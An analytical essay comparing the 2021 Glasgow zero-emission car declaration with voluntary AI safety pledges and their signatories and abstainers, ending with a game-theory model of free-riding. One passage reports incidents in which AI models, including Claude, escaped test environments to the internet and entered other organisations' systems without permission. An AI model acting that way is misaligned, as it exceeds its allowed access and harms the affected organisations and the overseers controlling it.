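# The 2021 Glasgow Declaration on zero-emission cars as a precedent for voluntary AI safety pledges

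## What the Glasgow Declaration asked for and who stayed out

On 10 November 2021, at the United Nations climate conference in Glasgow (COP26), the British government launched a declaration on cars and vans, usually called the Glasgow Declaration. National governments, cities, carmakers, fleet owners and investors signed it, promising to work towards making every new car and van a zero-emission vehicle (ZEV). In practice, this means a battery-electric or hydrogen fuel-cell model and excludes plug-in hybrids. The promise has no legal force. China, the United States and Germany did not sign, and neither did Toyota or Volkswagen, then the world's two largest carmakers. The declaration is separate from the Glasgow Climate Pact, the wider agreement that governments negotiated at the same conference.

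AI developers and governments have since made similar promises about safety, and some of the largest have declined some of them. The car declaration has a longer record, which makes it useful for examining whether such promises change how companies and governments behave or mainly change who bears the blame.

Here, a voluntary pledge is a public promise by a company or government that no law requires and no penalty enforces. An abstainer is a company or government that could have signed the pledge but did not. Coverage is the share of the relevant market, production or risk that the signatories account for, so a pledge with hundreds of small signatories can still have low coverage. Additionality is the change in behaviour that a pledge causes. It is hard to measure because a company that already planned to go electric gives up little by signing. Reputational risk is the expected harm to a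 company or government from public blame for refusing, breaking or withdrawing from a pledge.

### Eight clauses and two footnotes

All signatories to the UK government's *COP26 declaration on accelerating the transition to 100% zero emission cars* undertake to "work towards" all new car and van sales being zero-emission globally by 2040, and by 2035 at the latest in "leading markets". Eight lettered clauses then set out a separate promise for each type of signatory. The last column of the table below gives the number of names on the 2021 list.

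| Clause | Who | Promise | Date | Names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Governments | Work towards all new sales being zero-emission | 2040, or 2035 in leading markets | 24 |
| B | Governments of emerging and developing economies | Work "intensely" towards faster adoption of ZEVs | None | 9 |
| C | Cities, states and regions | Work towards converting their own fleets, and adopt helpful policies as far as their powers allow | 2035 for the fleets | 40 |
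| D | Carmakers | Work towards 100% zero-emission new sales in leading markets | 2035 | 11 |
| E | Fleet owners and shared-mobility platforms | Work towards fully zero-emission fleets | 2030 | 28 |
| F | Investors in carmakers | Support the transition and press the carmakers whose shares they hold | 2035 in leading markets | 13 |
| G | Financial institutions | Support the transition with capital and financial products | 2035 in leading markets | 2 |
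| H | Others | Support the transition | 2035 in leading markets | 17 |

"Work towards" is a promise of effort. A carmaker that tries hard but reaches only 60% electric sales in 2035 has arguably kept its word, even though it missed the goal. The fleet owners' clause, which has the earliest deadline of the eight clauses, uses the same wording.

Clause D, which covers carmakers, is narrower than much of the press coverage suggested. Newspapers reported that Ford, General Motors and Mercedes-Benz had agreed to work towards selling only zero-emission vehicles by 2040. But Clause D covers only leading markets and has no 2040 date. The 2040 goal applies to carmakers only through the sentence that all signatories share. The carmakers also promise to proceed "as we help build customer demand", which leaves them room to blame customers if sales disappoint. They undertook to have a business strategy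 "in line with achieving this ambition". An outsider could have tried to check this by asking to see the strategy in 2022, though no signatory had a duty to show it.

Clause B is weaker still. Its signatories set no date for their promise and call on developed countries for more support. India, then the world's fourth-largest car market, signed under this clause. It attached a note saying that two- and three-wheelers make up more than 80% of its vehicle sales and that other governments should support electrifying those too. Countries did not divide between clauses A and B by income or market size in any obvious way. Cambodia, Cape Verde and El Salvador signed under the stricter clause A, while Mexico and Turkey signed under B.

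Which date applies to whom depends on the phrase "leading markets", which the signatories never defined. The declaration has only two footnotes, both reproduced in Sharing4Good's *COP26 declaration on accelerating the transition to 100% zero emission cars*, a copy of the original government page, and neither defines the phrase. The first, which reads like a leftover drafting instruction, includes "We will make clear this declaration is not legally binding" and a few words about its global focus. The second defines a zero-emission car or van as one that produces no greenhouse gases at the tailpipe. A carmaker can therefore decide for itself whether Mexico, Thailand or even China is a leading market, and so which territory its promise covers.

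Measuring progress requires a definition of "leading markets", the group to which the 2035 target applies. *Zero Emission Vehicles Declaration* (Hoppe and Scheewel, 2026), an assessment for the research group NewClimate Institute, compares the 2035 target with sales in advanced economies and the 2040 target with sales in developing economies other than China. This reading is sensible, but it leaves China, the world's largest car market, out of both groups.

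The declaration also lacks other parts of an enforceable agreement: an interim target, a duty to report, a penalty and a procedure for leaving. The lack of an interim target was probably a choice. *COP30 Progress Update* (Kok, 2025) describes a parallel pledge on trucks and buses that has one, with a goal of 30% zero-emission sales by 2030 and 100% by 2040. Carmakers under clause D have no deadline before 2035, fourteen years after they signed, when few of the executives who signed will still be in post.

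### Who signed, and how much of the market they had

Six large carmakers signed the declaration: Ford, General Motors, Mercedes-Benz, Volvo Cars, Jaguar Land Rover and BYD, the Chinese maker of electric cars and batteries. Five small firms also signed (Avera Electric Vehicles, Etrio, Gayam Motor Works, MOBI and Quantum Motors). Toyota, Volkswagen, Hyundai-Kia, Renault, Nissan, Honda, BMW and Stellantis, the owner of Fiat, Chrysler and Peugeot, did not. S&P Global's *COP26* (2021) also lists SAIC, a Chinese state-owned group, as a non-signatory.

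A straight line between two published sales figures puts the signatories' share of world output in 2021 at about 21%. A New York Times report reposted by Energy Bulletin put the signing carmakers at roughly a quarter of global sales in 2019. The Accelerating to Zero Coalition, which now hosts the declaration, put the six large signatories at 19% of the light-duty market (cars, vans and other light vehicles) in 2022. Falling from 25% to 19% over three years is 2 percentage points a year, which gives 25 − (2 × 2) = 21% for 2021. Shares of sales over a whole year should be close to shares of production.

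The carmakers that signed therefore accounted for about a fifth of world sales, though this estimate is quite uncertain. Part of the apparent decline may come from different counting methods, and the coalition's data for General Motors include cars sold by its joint ventures in China. The five small firms are unlikely to change the total much. Since clause D applies only in leading markets, the carmakers' own promise covered less than a fifth of world sales, and without a definition of those markets nobody can say how much less.

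Coverage among governments was similar. China, the United States, Japan, Germany and France did not sign on the day. Hoppe and Scheewel calculated that by 2025, after France and Spain had joined, the signatory countries still made up only a quarter of the world light-duty market. California, New York State, Washington State and Seoul signed even though their national governments did not. Under clause C, they promised to convert their own fleets and adopt helpful policies, but not to end sales of petrol cars on their territory.

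### The reasons the abstainers gave

Toyota's main objection was that 2040 was too soon for poorer parts of Asia, Africa and the Middle East that lacked "the environment to promote electrification", according to Azeez's CNN report, *Top automakers won’t commit to selling only zero-emission cars by 2040*. Kohei Yoshina, a manager in Toyota's zero-emission division, played down the value of a joint statement, saying the important thing was that each company was making an effort towards carbon neutrality and that there were "many different ways" to do that.

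Volkswagen also pointed to regional differences and argued that an electric car running on coal power still causes emissions. In *COP 26*, a spokesman told the BBC that with major markets so reliant on fossil fuels, "the argument isn't there" for a 2035 promise. BMW cited "considerable uncertainty" about support for a worldwide shift but insisted that its own technology was ready. In a Reuters report carried by IENE's *Countries, Cities, Carmakers Commit to End Fossil-Fuel Vehicles By 2040* (2021), an industry source said some carmakers disliked having to commit to a costly change of technology when governments made no matching commitment to build chargers and strengthen the grid.

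The regional argument fits the declaration's shared sentence better than it fits clause D, which committed carmakers to nothing specific about Africa or the Middle East. Volkswagen had already announced that it would sell only battery-electric models in Europe by 2035, which is close to what the clause would have required of it there. From the outside, the obstacle appears to have been the United States and China, which Volkswagen's European plan did not cover and which could easily be counted as leading markets. The drafters never settled whether they were, which may have discouraged some carmakers from signing as well as making the clause less clear.

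The Financial Times, as relayed by Autocar, gave a different explanation, reporting that the refusal of China, Germany and the United States to sign was a key reason some carmakers declined after months of negotiation. If so, those companies saw no sign of coming rules from the governments of their biggest markets and kept their options open. This is plausible and fits the complaint about chargers, but it cannot be the whole explanation. Ford and General Motors are American, Mercedes-Benz is German and BYD is Chinese, so four of the six large signatories signed without their home governments. Carmakers could also have influenced governments, at least in Germany, where the industry was divided between electrification and synthetic fuels.

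Germany, Europe's largest car-producing country, gave synthetic fuels as its stated reason for not signing. These fuels are made with renewable energy and can be burned in an ordinary engine. Supporters consider them climate-neutral over their life cycle, but a car that burns them still emits carbon dioxide from its exhaust, so the tailpipe definition in the second footnote rules it out. Andreas Scheuer, the transport minister in the caretaker government, rejected the declaration on that ground. He expected engines that run on fossil fuel to disappear in 2035 but argued that "the combustion technology will still be needed", according to DW's *New alliance for combustion engine phaseout* (2021). The environment ministry cared less about the objection. Its spokesman called the disagreement a "marginal aspect" on which the cabinet had no consensus, and Jochen Flasbarth, of the same ministry,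 said the British hosts had created an "unnecessary barrier" with the footnote. The footnote may have been a convenient reason to stay out rather than the real one.

News coverage of the launch contains little about why China and the United States declined. David Bailey, a business professor at the University of Birmingham, suggested to the BBC that a 2035 target would be unpopular in the United States, where people like big pick-up trucks, and that a Chinese target would draw attention to China's coal-fired power stations. Bailey was guessing as an outside observer, not reporting either government's reasons.

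### Plans that came before the pledge

Many signatories had already promised as much or more. General Motors had announced in January 2021 that it aimed to stop selling new petrol cars and light trucks by 2035. Volvo Cars intended to be fully electric by 2030. Daimler, then the owner of Mercedes-Benz, signed and said its own objectives were "even more ambitious". Britain already had a 2030 date for ending sales of new petrol and diesel cars. Chile had adopted a target of 100% zero-emission sales by 2035 one month before the conference. Hoppe and Scheewel conclude that domestic politics mainly drove Chile's ambition and that the declaration probably reinforced it.

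Some abstainers also had plans to switch to zero-emission cars. CarExpert's *Every carmaker that pledged to stop selling fossil fuel vehicles by 2040* noted that Honda had said it would sell only electric and fuel-cell vehicles by 2040. Bateman's Euronews report, *COP26*, listed Stellantis's plans to make Opel all-electric in Europe by 2028 and Alfa Romeo electric by 2027. Signatories and abstainers therefore overlapped in their ambitions, but they differed in other ways before anyone signed. Readers who compare the two groups can mistake these earlier differences, known as a selection effect, for the effect of the pledge.

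The declaration's added effect is better sought among signatories that had not already made the same promise. Croatia had made no such commitment before, according to the New York Times, and neither had Turkey, Ghana or Rwanda, although those three signed under clause B, so the only date they accepted was the one in the declaration's shared sentence. Washington State had made no formal pledge either. Energy Institute's *Pledge to accelerate transition to zero emission cars and vans* names El Salvador, New Zealand and the British supermarket chain Sainsbury's as making new commitments. None of these signatories is a large car market or makes cars on the scale of the companies that stayed out.

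Those who stayed out were criticised the same day. Helen Clarkson, head of the non-profit Climate Group, placed them "on the wrong side of history" in a statement that Michigan Public (2021) carried. CNN, the BBC and Euronews all put the refusals in their headlines. Martin Kaiser of Greenpeace Germany said that Volkswagen, Toyota and Hyundai "could not even bring themselves to sign". He also criticised the declaration itself as too weak for the climate, but the companies he named were those that had not signed it.

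### How many governments signed, and who has joined since

Published counts of the national signatories range from 23 to 39, apparently for the same event, mostly because some include only the countries under clause A while others add the nine emerging and developing economies under clause B. DW gave 24, the number under clause A. S&P Global gave 33, the total for both clauses and the correct figure for launch day. Argus Media's *Zero-emission vehicles pledge gets 23 countries* (2021) seems to have used a clause A list that was one name short. The New York Times settled on 30 after the organisers' news releases had given 29 and 31.

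Hoppe and Scheewel give 39 as the number of governments that signed at the 2021 launch, but the launch list has 33. Later lists show where the 39 probably came from. By July 2023, the Accelerating to Zero Coalition's *Signatories* page had 41 governments. Cambodia was no longer listed, and nine governments had joined: France, Spain, Belgium, Greece, Malta, Liechtenstein, the Holy See, Armenia and Ukraine. Colombia, Costa Rica and Nigeria signed later, bringing the total to 44, where it stood in June 2026. Subtracting the five later joiners that Hoppe and Scheewel name (France, Spain, Colombia, Costa Rica and Nigeria) leaves 39, so their launch figure appears to include seven governments that were not on the launch list. The coalition's web summary of its 2025 report has 54 government signatories, most likely a slip, since the report itself has 44.

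Cambodia is a small car market, but its departure shows how easily a signatory can leave. The country was listed under the stricter clause in 2021 and was absent from the list by mid-2023, and the list has no note about the change.

The Accelerating to Zero Coalition took over the declaration at the next climate conference, COP27, in November 2022. Its founding partners were the British government, the UN climate champions' team, the Climate Group, the Drive Electric Campaign and the International Council on Clean Transportation, a research organisation that runs the secretariat. The UK government's *UK and partners launch new measures at COP27 Solutions Day* (2022) puts the number of signatories of all kinds at 214, up from 130 at COP26. Growth then slowed, with Kok counting 237 three years later, and it seems to have stopped since, as the figures that Hoppe and Scheewel give for June 2026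 add up to the same total.

The Accelerating to Zero Coalition publicises signatories' efforts, tracks their progress and points them to sources of help. Signing can bring practical benefits for poorer countries. Kenya, for example, gained access to a technical-assistance service and in 2023 became the first country to apply to it. The coalition does not enforce anything, and signatories do not have to report to it, so its tracking relies largely on commercial sales databases. Its May 2026 update, *Tracking Progress*, lacks sales data for 17 of the 44 governments. The electric-vehicle figures for the other 27 include plug-in hybrids, which do not meet the declaration's standard of zero tailpipe emissions.

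Fourteen carmakers were on the list in 2026, three more than at the launch. Lotus, the Vietnamese firm VinFast and Volt Motors had joined by July 2023, while MOBI had moved to the category of other signatories. None of the large carmakers that declined to sign in 2021 appears to have joined since. In 2026 the coalition could find sales data for seven signatory carmakers, evidently the original six and VinFast. France changed its mind and joined, but Renault was still missing from the list eight months later, which is weak evidence against the idea that carmakers wait for their home governments. Germany, China and the United States had still not joined at that point, so Renault's absence is little help in judging whether carmakers wait for the largest markets.

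## Voluntary AI safety pledges and the companies and governments that declined them

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The best models of 2023 are no longer in this category, so a pledge about frontier AI covers a changing group of products. By contrast, the standard for a zero-emission car is fixed at no greenhouse gas emissions from the tailpipe.

Several AI pledges also involve a frontier safety framework, a document in which a company publishes which AI risks it will test for, the thresholds at which it will act, and what it will do. The company writes the framework itself and sets its own thresholds. A typical framework starts from a danger such as help with making a biological weapon. The company describes how capable a model would have to be to make that danger seriously worse, promises to test for that level, and lists the protections it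 will add if a model reaches it.

Carmakers had one declaration to sign or decline in 2021. AI developers and governments have had at least eight comparable texts to consider since July 2023, and could sign some and decline others.

### The White House and Seoul commitments

The Biden administration obtained the first set of promises in July 2023. Seven companies made them, according to a White House fact sheet from that September, copied on Longterm Wiki. They were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The companies promised to test models before release, partly with outside experts, for dangers such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks. They also promised to share information about risks, protect model weights (the trained numbers that let anyone who has them run a model), reward outsiders who report flaws, label AI-generated sound and images, and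 publish what their models can and cannot do. Two vaguer promises were about researching social risks and using AI on large public problems.

The promises about particular models applied only to models more powerful than the leading ones already released, such as OpenAI's GPT-4, so they covered no model the public could use when the companies signed. The companies set no deadlines and appointed no outsider to check whether they kept their promises.

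Eight more companies joined in September 2023: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI (The Verge, *More companies commit to the White House AI safety accord*). Apple followed in July 2024. No developer is known to have refused, but the White House chose whom to approach, so a company's absence is weak evidence that it was unwilling to sign. Elon Musk's xAI, for example, was announced only days before the first signing.

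The Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which the British and South Korean governments announced at a summit in May 2024, went considerably further than the Glasgow Declaration, in which carmakers promised only to "work towards" each goal. Each Seoul signatory promised to publish a frontier safety framework by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, setting out the threshold at which a severe risk becomes intolerable and how the company would keep its models below it. If the company could not do so, it would not develop or deploy the model. However, a company can choose a threshold it does not expect to reach.

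Sixteen companies signed at the launch, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI, Samsung, xAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu. Nvidia, the American start-up Magic, and the Chinese firms MiniMax and 01.AI joined later. Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance and Tencent, which are all far larger than the three Chinese signatories, did not sign. Neither did DeepSeek, whose cheap and capable models drew worldwide attention in January 2025.

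None of these five appears to have publicly explained its absence. In December 2024, a group of Chinese developers that included DeepSeek and Alibaba signed a separate set of commitments from a Chinese industry alliance, so dislike of safety promises is probably not the whole reason. They may have preferred a domestic text to one written by foreign governments. Volkswagen's position in 2021 was somewhat similar, since it had its own European plan but did not sign the shared declaration.

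### Refusals in Paris and Brussels, and a gentler text in New Delhi

At the Paris summit in February 2025, about sixty governments, including China, India and most of the European Union, signed a statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI. The United States and Britain refused to sign. Britain and China had taken the opposite positions on the Glasgow Declaration, which Britain launched and China declined.

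Britain objected that the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal properly with national security. The US government published no detailed explanation, but Vice President JD Vance warned in a speech at the summit that heavy regulation could kill the industry. Britain therefore thought the statement did too little about dangers, while the US seemed to fear that such statements would lead to heavy regulation. The statement contained few concrete safety measures and no deadline. Headlines that both countries "refused to sign" were accurate but a poor guide to what either would do about AI safety.

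The refusals that summer concerned a much more demanding document, the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI (models that can do many kinds of task), which the European Commission published in July 2025. Its three chapters cover transparency, copyright, and safety and security, and the last applies only to the most capable models. Developers who sign the safety and security chapter commit to writing a frontier safety framework, testing for four named dangers (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattack; and harmful manipulation), bringing in outside evaluators in most cases, and reporting serious incidents to the EU's AI Office.

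The Code is only loosely a voluntary pledge. No law requires a company to sign, but the EU's AI Act requires every developer that sells such models in Europe to meet the underlying duties, and the Code is one accepted way to show compliance. A company that doesn't sign must therefore find another way to show that it meets those duties, which is different from Toyota's position after Glasgow.

About two dozen companies signed that summer, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Meta refused, and Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, wrote in July 2025 that Europe was on the wrong path on AI. He said the Code created legal uncertainty for developers and contained measures well beyond the AI Act. He predicted that it would slow the development and release of frontier models in Europe and hold back European companies that wanted to build on them. He also cited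 a letter in which more than forty large European businesses had asked the Commission to delay the rules.

Kaplan's short statement did not call any specific safety test unreasonable. Meta had already accepted the idea of a framework with thresholds when it signed in Seoul. In Brussels, it apparently turned down a version of that idea because a regulator would read the framework and could hold it against the company. This is an inference from the two texts, but it fits Meta's complaint about legal uncertainty better than a general hostility to testing would.

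xAI split the Code, signing the safety and security chapter and declining the other two. It called the copyright rules an overreach and considered parts of the Code harmful to innovation. It must still show by some other means that it meets the transparency and copyright duties. A carmaker in Glasgow could only take its clause or leave it. The Code's division by subject let a company with a grievance about copyright stay inside the part about catastrophic risk. No large Chinese developer was on the Commission's list that summer.

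The commitments at the next summit, in New Delhi in February 2026, were easy to accept. The Indian government announced that developers including Sarvam and BharatGen, along with large foreign AI companies, had agreed to share anonymised data on how people use AI and to improve testing in more languages. Both could be useful, particularly to countries where English-language tests are a poor guide to how a model performs. But neither promise limits what a company may build or includes anything like the Seoul thresholds, so signing them is poor evidence of willingness to accept restraint.

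### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

On 29 September 2026, President Donald Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" was the administration's new official term for AI in general. The document is also titled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

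Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out four layers of control for companies that train and deploy frontier models:

1. Internal controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and deployment. These cover cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and companies should also ensure that models do not hack or enter technical systems in unintended ways.
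2. An internal team that checks whether the controls work and whether staff fix the problems they find.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator who assesses the same controls.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from the control teams and from both sets of auditors, and ensures that the company fixes the problems.

The promise to prevent hacking clearly stemmed from recent incidents at three of the six signatories. Anthropic had reported four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from test environments and then got into other organisations' systems without permission. OpenAI and Meta had disclosed similar testing incidents.

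The first two layers overlap with what the Seoul signatories had already undertaken. The other two, an outside auditor and a board committee that hears from that auditor, add more. But none of the four includes a threshold at which a company would have to hold a model back, an idea the Seoul signatories had accepted two years earlier. A company could satisfy all four and still release a dangerous model if its own controls allowed it.

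The six signatories were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. Their chief executives signed, except at OpenAI, where the president, Greg Brockman, signed. Trump told reporters that "a large group" of AI leaders had signed, according to *Read the deal* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026), but there were six companies.

Meta's part in the accord contrasts with its refusal in Brussels. *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump's AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026) traced the idea to Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive. According to *'This is a start': Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026), Zuckerberg talked with Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, when they sat together at a state dinner for China's president, Xi Jinping. He then discussed principles with Jensen Huang of Nvidia and circulated a draft before the lunch, and Huang gathered support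 among the guests. Politico's sources called Zuckerberg the chief architect, although two of them said Huang and administration officials also helped shape the text. Meta declined to comment to Politico.

The developer that objected most publicly to the European text wrote much of the American one. The accord creates no new regulatory requirement and has no penalties or timeline. Its signatories acknowledged that it might eventually make sense to turn the measures into law, while Trump described their promise as morally binding and said the companies should police themselves. A company that drafts its own pledge is likely to write one it finds acceptable, so its signature may not indicate a change of course.

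Those involved disagreed about how much the accord had settled. Basu (2026) reported in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called it only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks presented it as the companies accepting responsibility for safety. Zuckerberg also called it a start and said it was something "the whole industry could come to".

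Microsoft and Amazon, two of the largest companies, did not sign, although Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, and Jeff Bezos, Amazon's founder and executive chairman, were both at the lunch. Neither company seems to have published a reason. Microsoft is unlikely to have declined out of a general reluctance to accept oversight, because it signed a more demanding text in Paris six weeks later. Both companies had also signed the White House commitments of 2023, the Seoul commitments and the European Code. They may have disliked a competitor's draft, or had too little time to read it, but this is guesswork.

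### Dates for the accord

The accord soon had a form of follow-up that the Glasgow Declaration never did. Within days of the lunch, Trump announced a government task force on AI (CBS News, *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*). Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. By mid-October, the task force was telling developers to report incidents and warning that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

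In early December the task force met the signatories and agreed on dates. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, lists five commitments from the White House statement. By 31 December 2026 each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls in place, and to "aim to hold" a meeting of an independent board committee that reviews compliance. The statement names SpaceX instead of xAI, which was on the September list, because SpaceX had bought xAI earlier in the year.

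The first dates fall three months after the signing, compared with fourteen years for clause D of the Glasgow Declaration. It is also easy to check whether Google has hired an external auditor by the end of December, since nobody needs to decide what counts as a leading market. But a company meets the December target just by hiring an auditor, and there is no date by which the auditor must finish any work. The company also picks the auditor and writes the minimum standards that the auditor will presumably apply.

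Accounts differ on how firm the dates are. LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, follows Semafor in calling them "binding" but adds that the consequences of missing them are unknown. Stan describes the pledges as still voluntary, which is the safer reading until the government names a penalty. Even so, companies have agreed dates with officials who can call them back to another meeting, which puts more pressure on a company that falls behind than the Accelerating to Zero Coalition can put on a carmaker.

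### The Paris Call and the Dumfries House Principles

The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security is the AI pledge that most resembles the Glasgow Declaration. President Emmanuel Macron of France launched it on 9 November 2026, when he hosted about fifty leaders, executives and researchers, many by video. Like the car declaration, it is a single document with separate promises for governments and companies. Policymakers, for instance, promise to offer whistleblowers confidential channels.

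Developers commit to disclose their models' capabilities, limits and known risks, and to build mechanisms that can shut a model down, including during training and internal use. They support evaluation by qualified independent evaluators "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". All signatories promise to comply strictly with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise, under those authorities' oversight. This promise goes beyond anything in the White House accord, at least for companies in countries that have such standards.

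The wording is weaker elsewhere. Developers "acknowledge" the danger that users will remove safeguards from openly released models, and signatories "recognize the value" of exploring whether a new mechanism for sharing incident reports would help. The text contains no dates. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, reports that the French group CeSIA said the text lacked enforcement power, and also notes the absence of shared risk limits.

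Published lists of signatories disagree, as they did after Glasgow. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway), ten companies and four civil-society groups, and describes the statement as open to new endorsements. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published a day later, lists nine governments, adding Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone, but only nine companies: Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI and Synthesia. The Japanese developer Sakana AI is missing from the later list, either because it withdrew or because it was left out.

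The text also differs between copies. The Canadian copy refers to urgent results in transparency, incident reporting and risk management, while the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) and the Dutch copy add "verification" without creating a procedure for it.

The United States, China and Germany are missing from both lists of governments, although Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, took part in the discussions. They are the same three large countries whose absence stood out in Glasgow. Google, Meta, Amazon, Nvidia and xAI are missing from both lists of companies. But OpenAI and Anthropic, which are among the leading developers of frontier AI, did sign, whereas the two largest carmakers stayed out of the Glasgow Declaration.

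The Dumfries House Principles of 4 December 2026 barely count as a pledge. After King Charles III held a meeting in Scotland in September, the Ditchley Foundation, a British charity that runs discussions on international affairs, developed ten principles with the participants. One is that AI should be safe, honest and transparent by design, and another is that caution at the frontier is common sense. LaCasse, citing the BBC, says that companies including Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia, Google and Microsoft signed. Constantin (2026), in *King Charles's AI summit produces 10 principles for human-centred AI*, reports only that people from those companies and Amazon worked on the text, and attributes this to Ditchley. *King Charles and tech giants set out principles for human-centred AI* (2026), a Reuters story in The Straits Times, also says that the companies helped develop the principles. Ditchley's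 own account, which is the better guide, describes them as contributors. Ditchley did not intend the principles as a system of regulation, and they set no deadline.

### Selective refusals and the gap in China

| Pledge | Signatories | Notable abstainers | Deadline | Monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, 2023 | 7 companies at launch, 16 by July 2024 | No known refusals | None | None |
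| Seoul commitments, 2024 | 16 companies at launch, 20 later, including Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI | Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance, DeepSeek, Tencent | Framework by February 2025 | Companies publish their own frameworks |
| Paris summit statement, 2025 | About 60 governments, including China | United States, Britain | None | None |
| EU Code of Practice, 2025 | About two dozen companies; xAI for one chapter only | Meta, large Chinese developers | Follows the AI Act | EU AI Office |
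| New Delhi commitments, 2026 | Indian developers and large foreign companies | No known refusals | None known | None known |
| White House accord, September 2026 | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI | Microsoft, Amazon | 31 December 2026 and 31 January 2027, set later | Government task force; auditors whom the companies hire |
| Paris Call, November 2026 | 9 governments and 9 companies on the Dutch list | United States, China, Germany; Google, Meta, Amazon, xAI | None | None yet; signatories plan to publish test results |
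| Dumfries House Principles, December 2026 | Disputed | Unclear | None | None |

No AI pledge matches the Glasgow Declaration exactly. Toyota and Volkswagen refused the only text on offer, whereas every leading American AI developer has signed at least one of several pledges. Five of these pledges include specific frontier safety commitments for companies: the two White House pledges, the Seoul commitments, the European Code and the Paris Call. OpenAI and Anthropic signed all five. Google and Microsoft each signed a different four. Meta, Amazon and Nvidia each signed three, and xAI signed two and one chapter of a third.

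This count gives equal weight to a promise to test a model and a promise to obey a regulator, although the two are not equal. Even so, it shows that the companies do not divide simply into responsible ones and holdouts. Meta's choices seem to depend on the terms. It accepted the three texts that left enforcement to the companies and did not join the two that involve oversight by public authorities. That explanation does not fit Google, which accepted the European Code, with its regulator, and then did not join the Paris Call. Each refusal needs its own explanation, and the companies have not explained several of them.

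The widest gap in participation is among Chinese developers. Three relatively small ones signed the Seoul commitments, and the largest have signed none of the five pledges. Both White House pledges were American arrangements that Chinese companies had little chance to join, so their absence there is weak evidence of their intentions. But the Seoul commitments admitted later joiners, any developer that offers models in Europe can sign the Code, and the Paris Call stayed open to endorsements after its launch. The large Chinese developers could have joined those three and did not. Their domestic commitments may lead them to do some of the same testing, but they have not promised foreign governments or rivals that they will hold back a model when a test goes badly.

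## What game theory predicts when large producers stay out

Toyota, Volkswagen and the largest Chinese AI developers all stayed out of pledges that some of their rivals signed. Economists have studied this kind of situation since the early 1990s with game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose. They mostly studied pollution treaties, but the reasoning applies to any restraint that burdens one producer and benefits many. Each producer would prefer to benefit from the others' restraint without holding back itself, which is called free-riding.

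### Ten producers and a costly promise

The standard model comes from the economist Scott Barrett's *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994), which starts from the fact that no third party can enforce a treaty between sovereign states. Such a treaty lasts only if it is self-enforcing, meaning that no signatory would do better by leaving and no outsider would do better by joining. Voluntary pledges have the same problem because no third party can enforce them either.

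Barrett's producers choose how much to restrain themselves. In a simpler version, each of ten equal producers either holds back or doesn't. A producer that holds back gives up 2.5 and provides each of the ten, itself included, with a benefit of 1. Acting alone would mean giving up 2.5 to gain 1, so no producer does it, even though the ten together would gain 10 from one producer giving up 2.5.

If some of them sign a pledge and decide as a group, they will hold back only if that benefits the group. With two signatories, each would gain 2 and lose 2.5 by holding back, so they do nothing. With three, each would gain 3 and lose 2.5, a net gain of 0.5, so three is the smallest group that benefits from holding back.

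If one of the three leaves, the other two no longer benefit from restraint, so they stop. The producer that left would then get nothing instead of 0.5, so each of the three stays. A fourth producer would get 4 − 2.5 = 1.5 by joining, but it already gets 3 without joining, so it stays out.

| Signatories | Net gain of each signatory | Gain of each abstainer | Total net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.5 | 3 | 22.5 |
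| 4 | 1.5 | 4 | 30 |
| 7 | 4.5 | 7 | 52.5 |
| 10 | 7.5 | – | 75 |

The pledge settles at three signatories and a total gain of 22.5, less than a third of the 75 possible if all ten signed. The seven that stay out receive 21 of the 22.5.

The UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) published a worked example of the version in which producers choose how much to do. It also has ten identical countries, and again three sign. Total net benefits are 38,000 with no agreement, 57,200 with the three-country agreement, and 200,000 if all ten cooperate, so the agreement captures about 12% of the possible improvement.

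In this model, large groups form mostly when there is little to gain. If each producer gives up 9.5 through restraint instead of 2.5, the members benefit only when all ten take part. All ten then sign, because the agreement would collapse if any one left, but their combined gain is only 5. A long list of signatories is therefore weak evidence that a pledge achieves much.

Later work has qualified these results but not overturned them. *Formation of international environmental agreements and payoff allocation* (Grabisch, Parilina and colleagues, 2026) reviews three decades of such models and reports that the early ones typically produced groups of two or three countries. Some models in which pollution builds up and membership can change over time allow a range of outcomes, including one in which every country joins.

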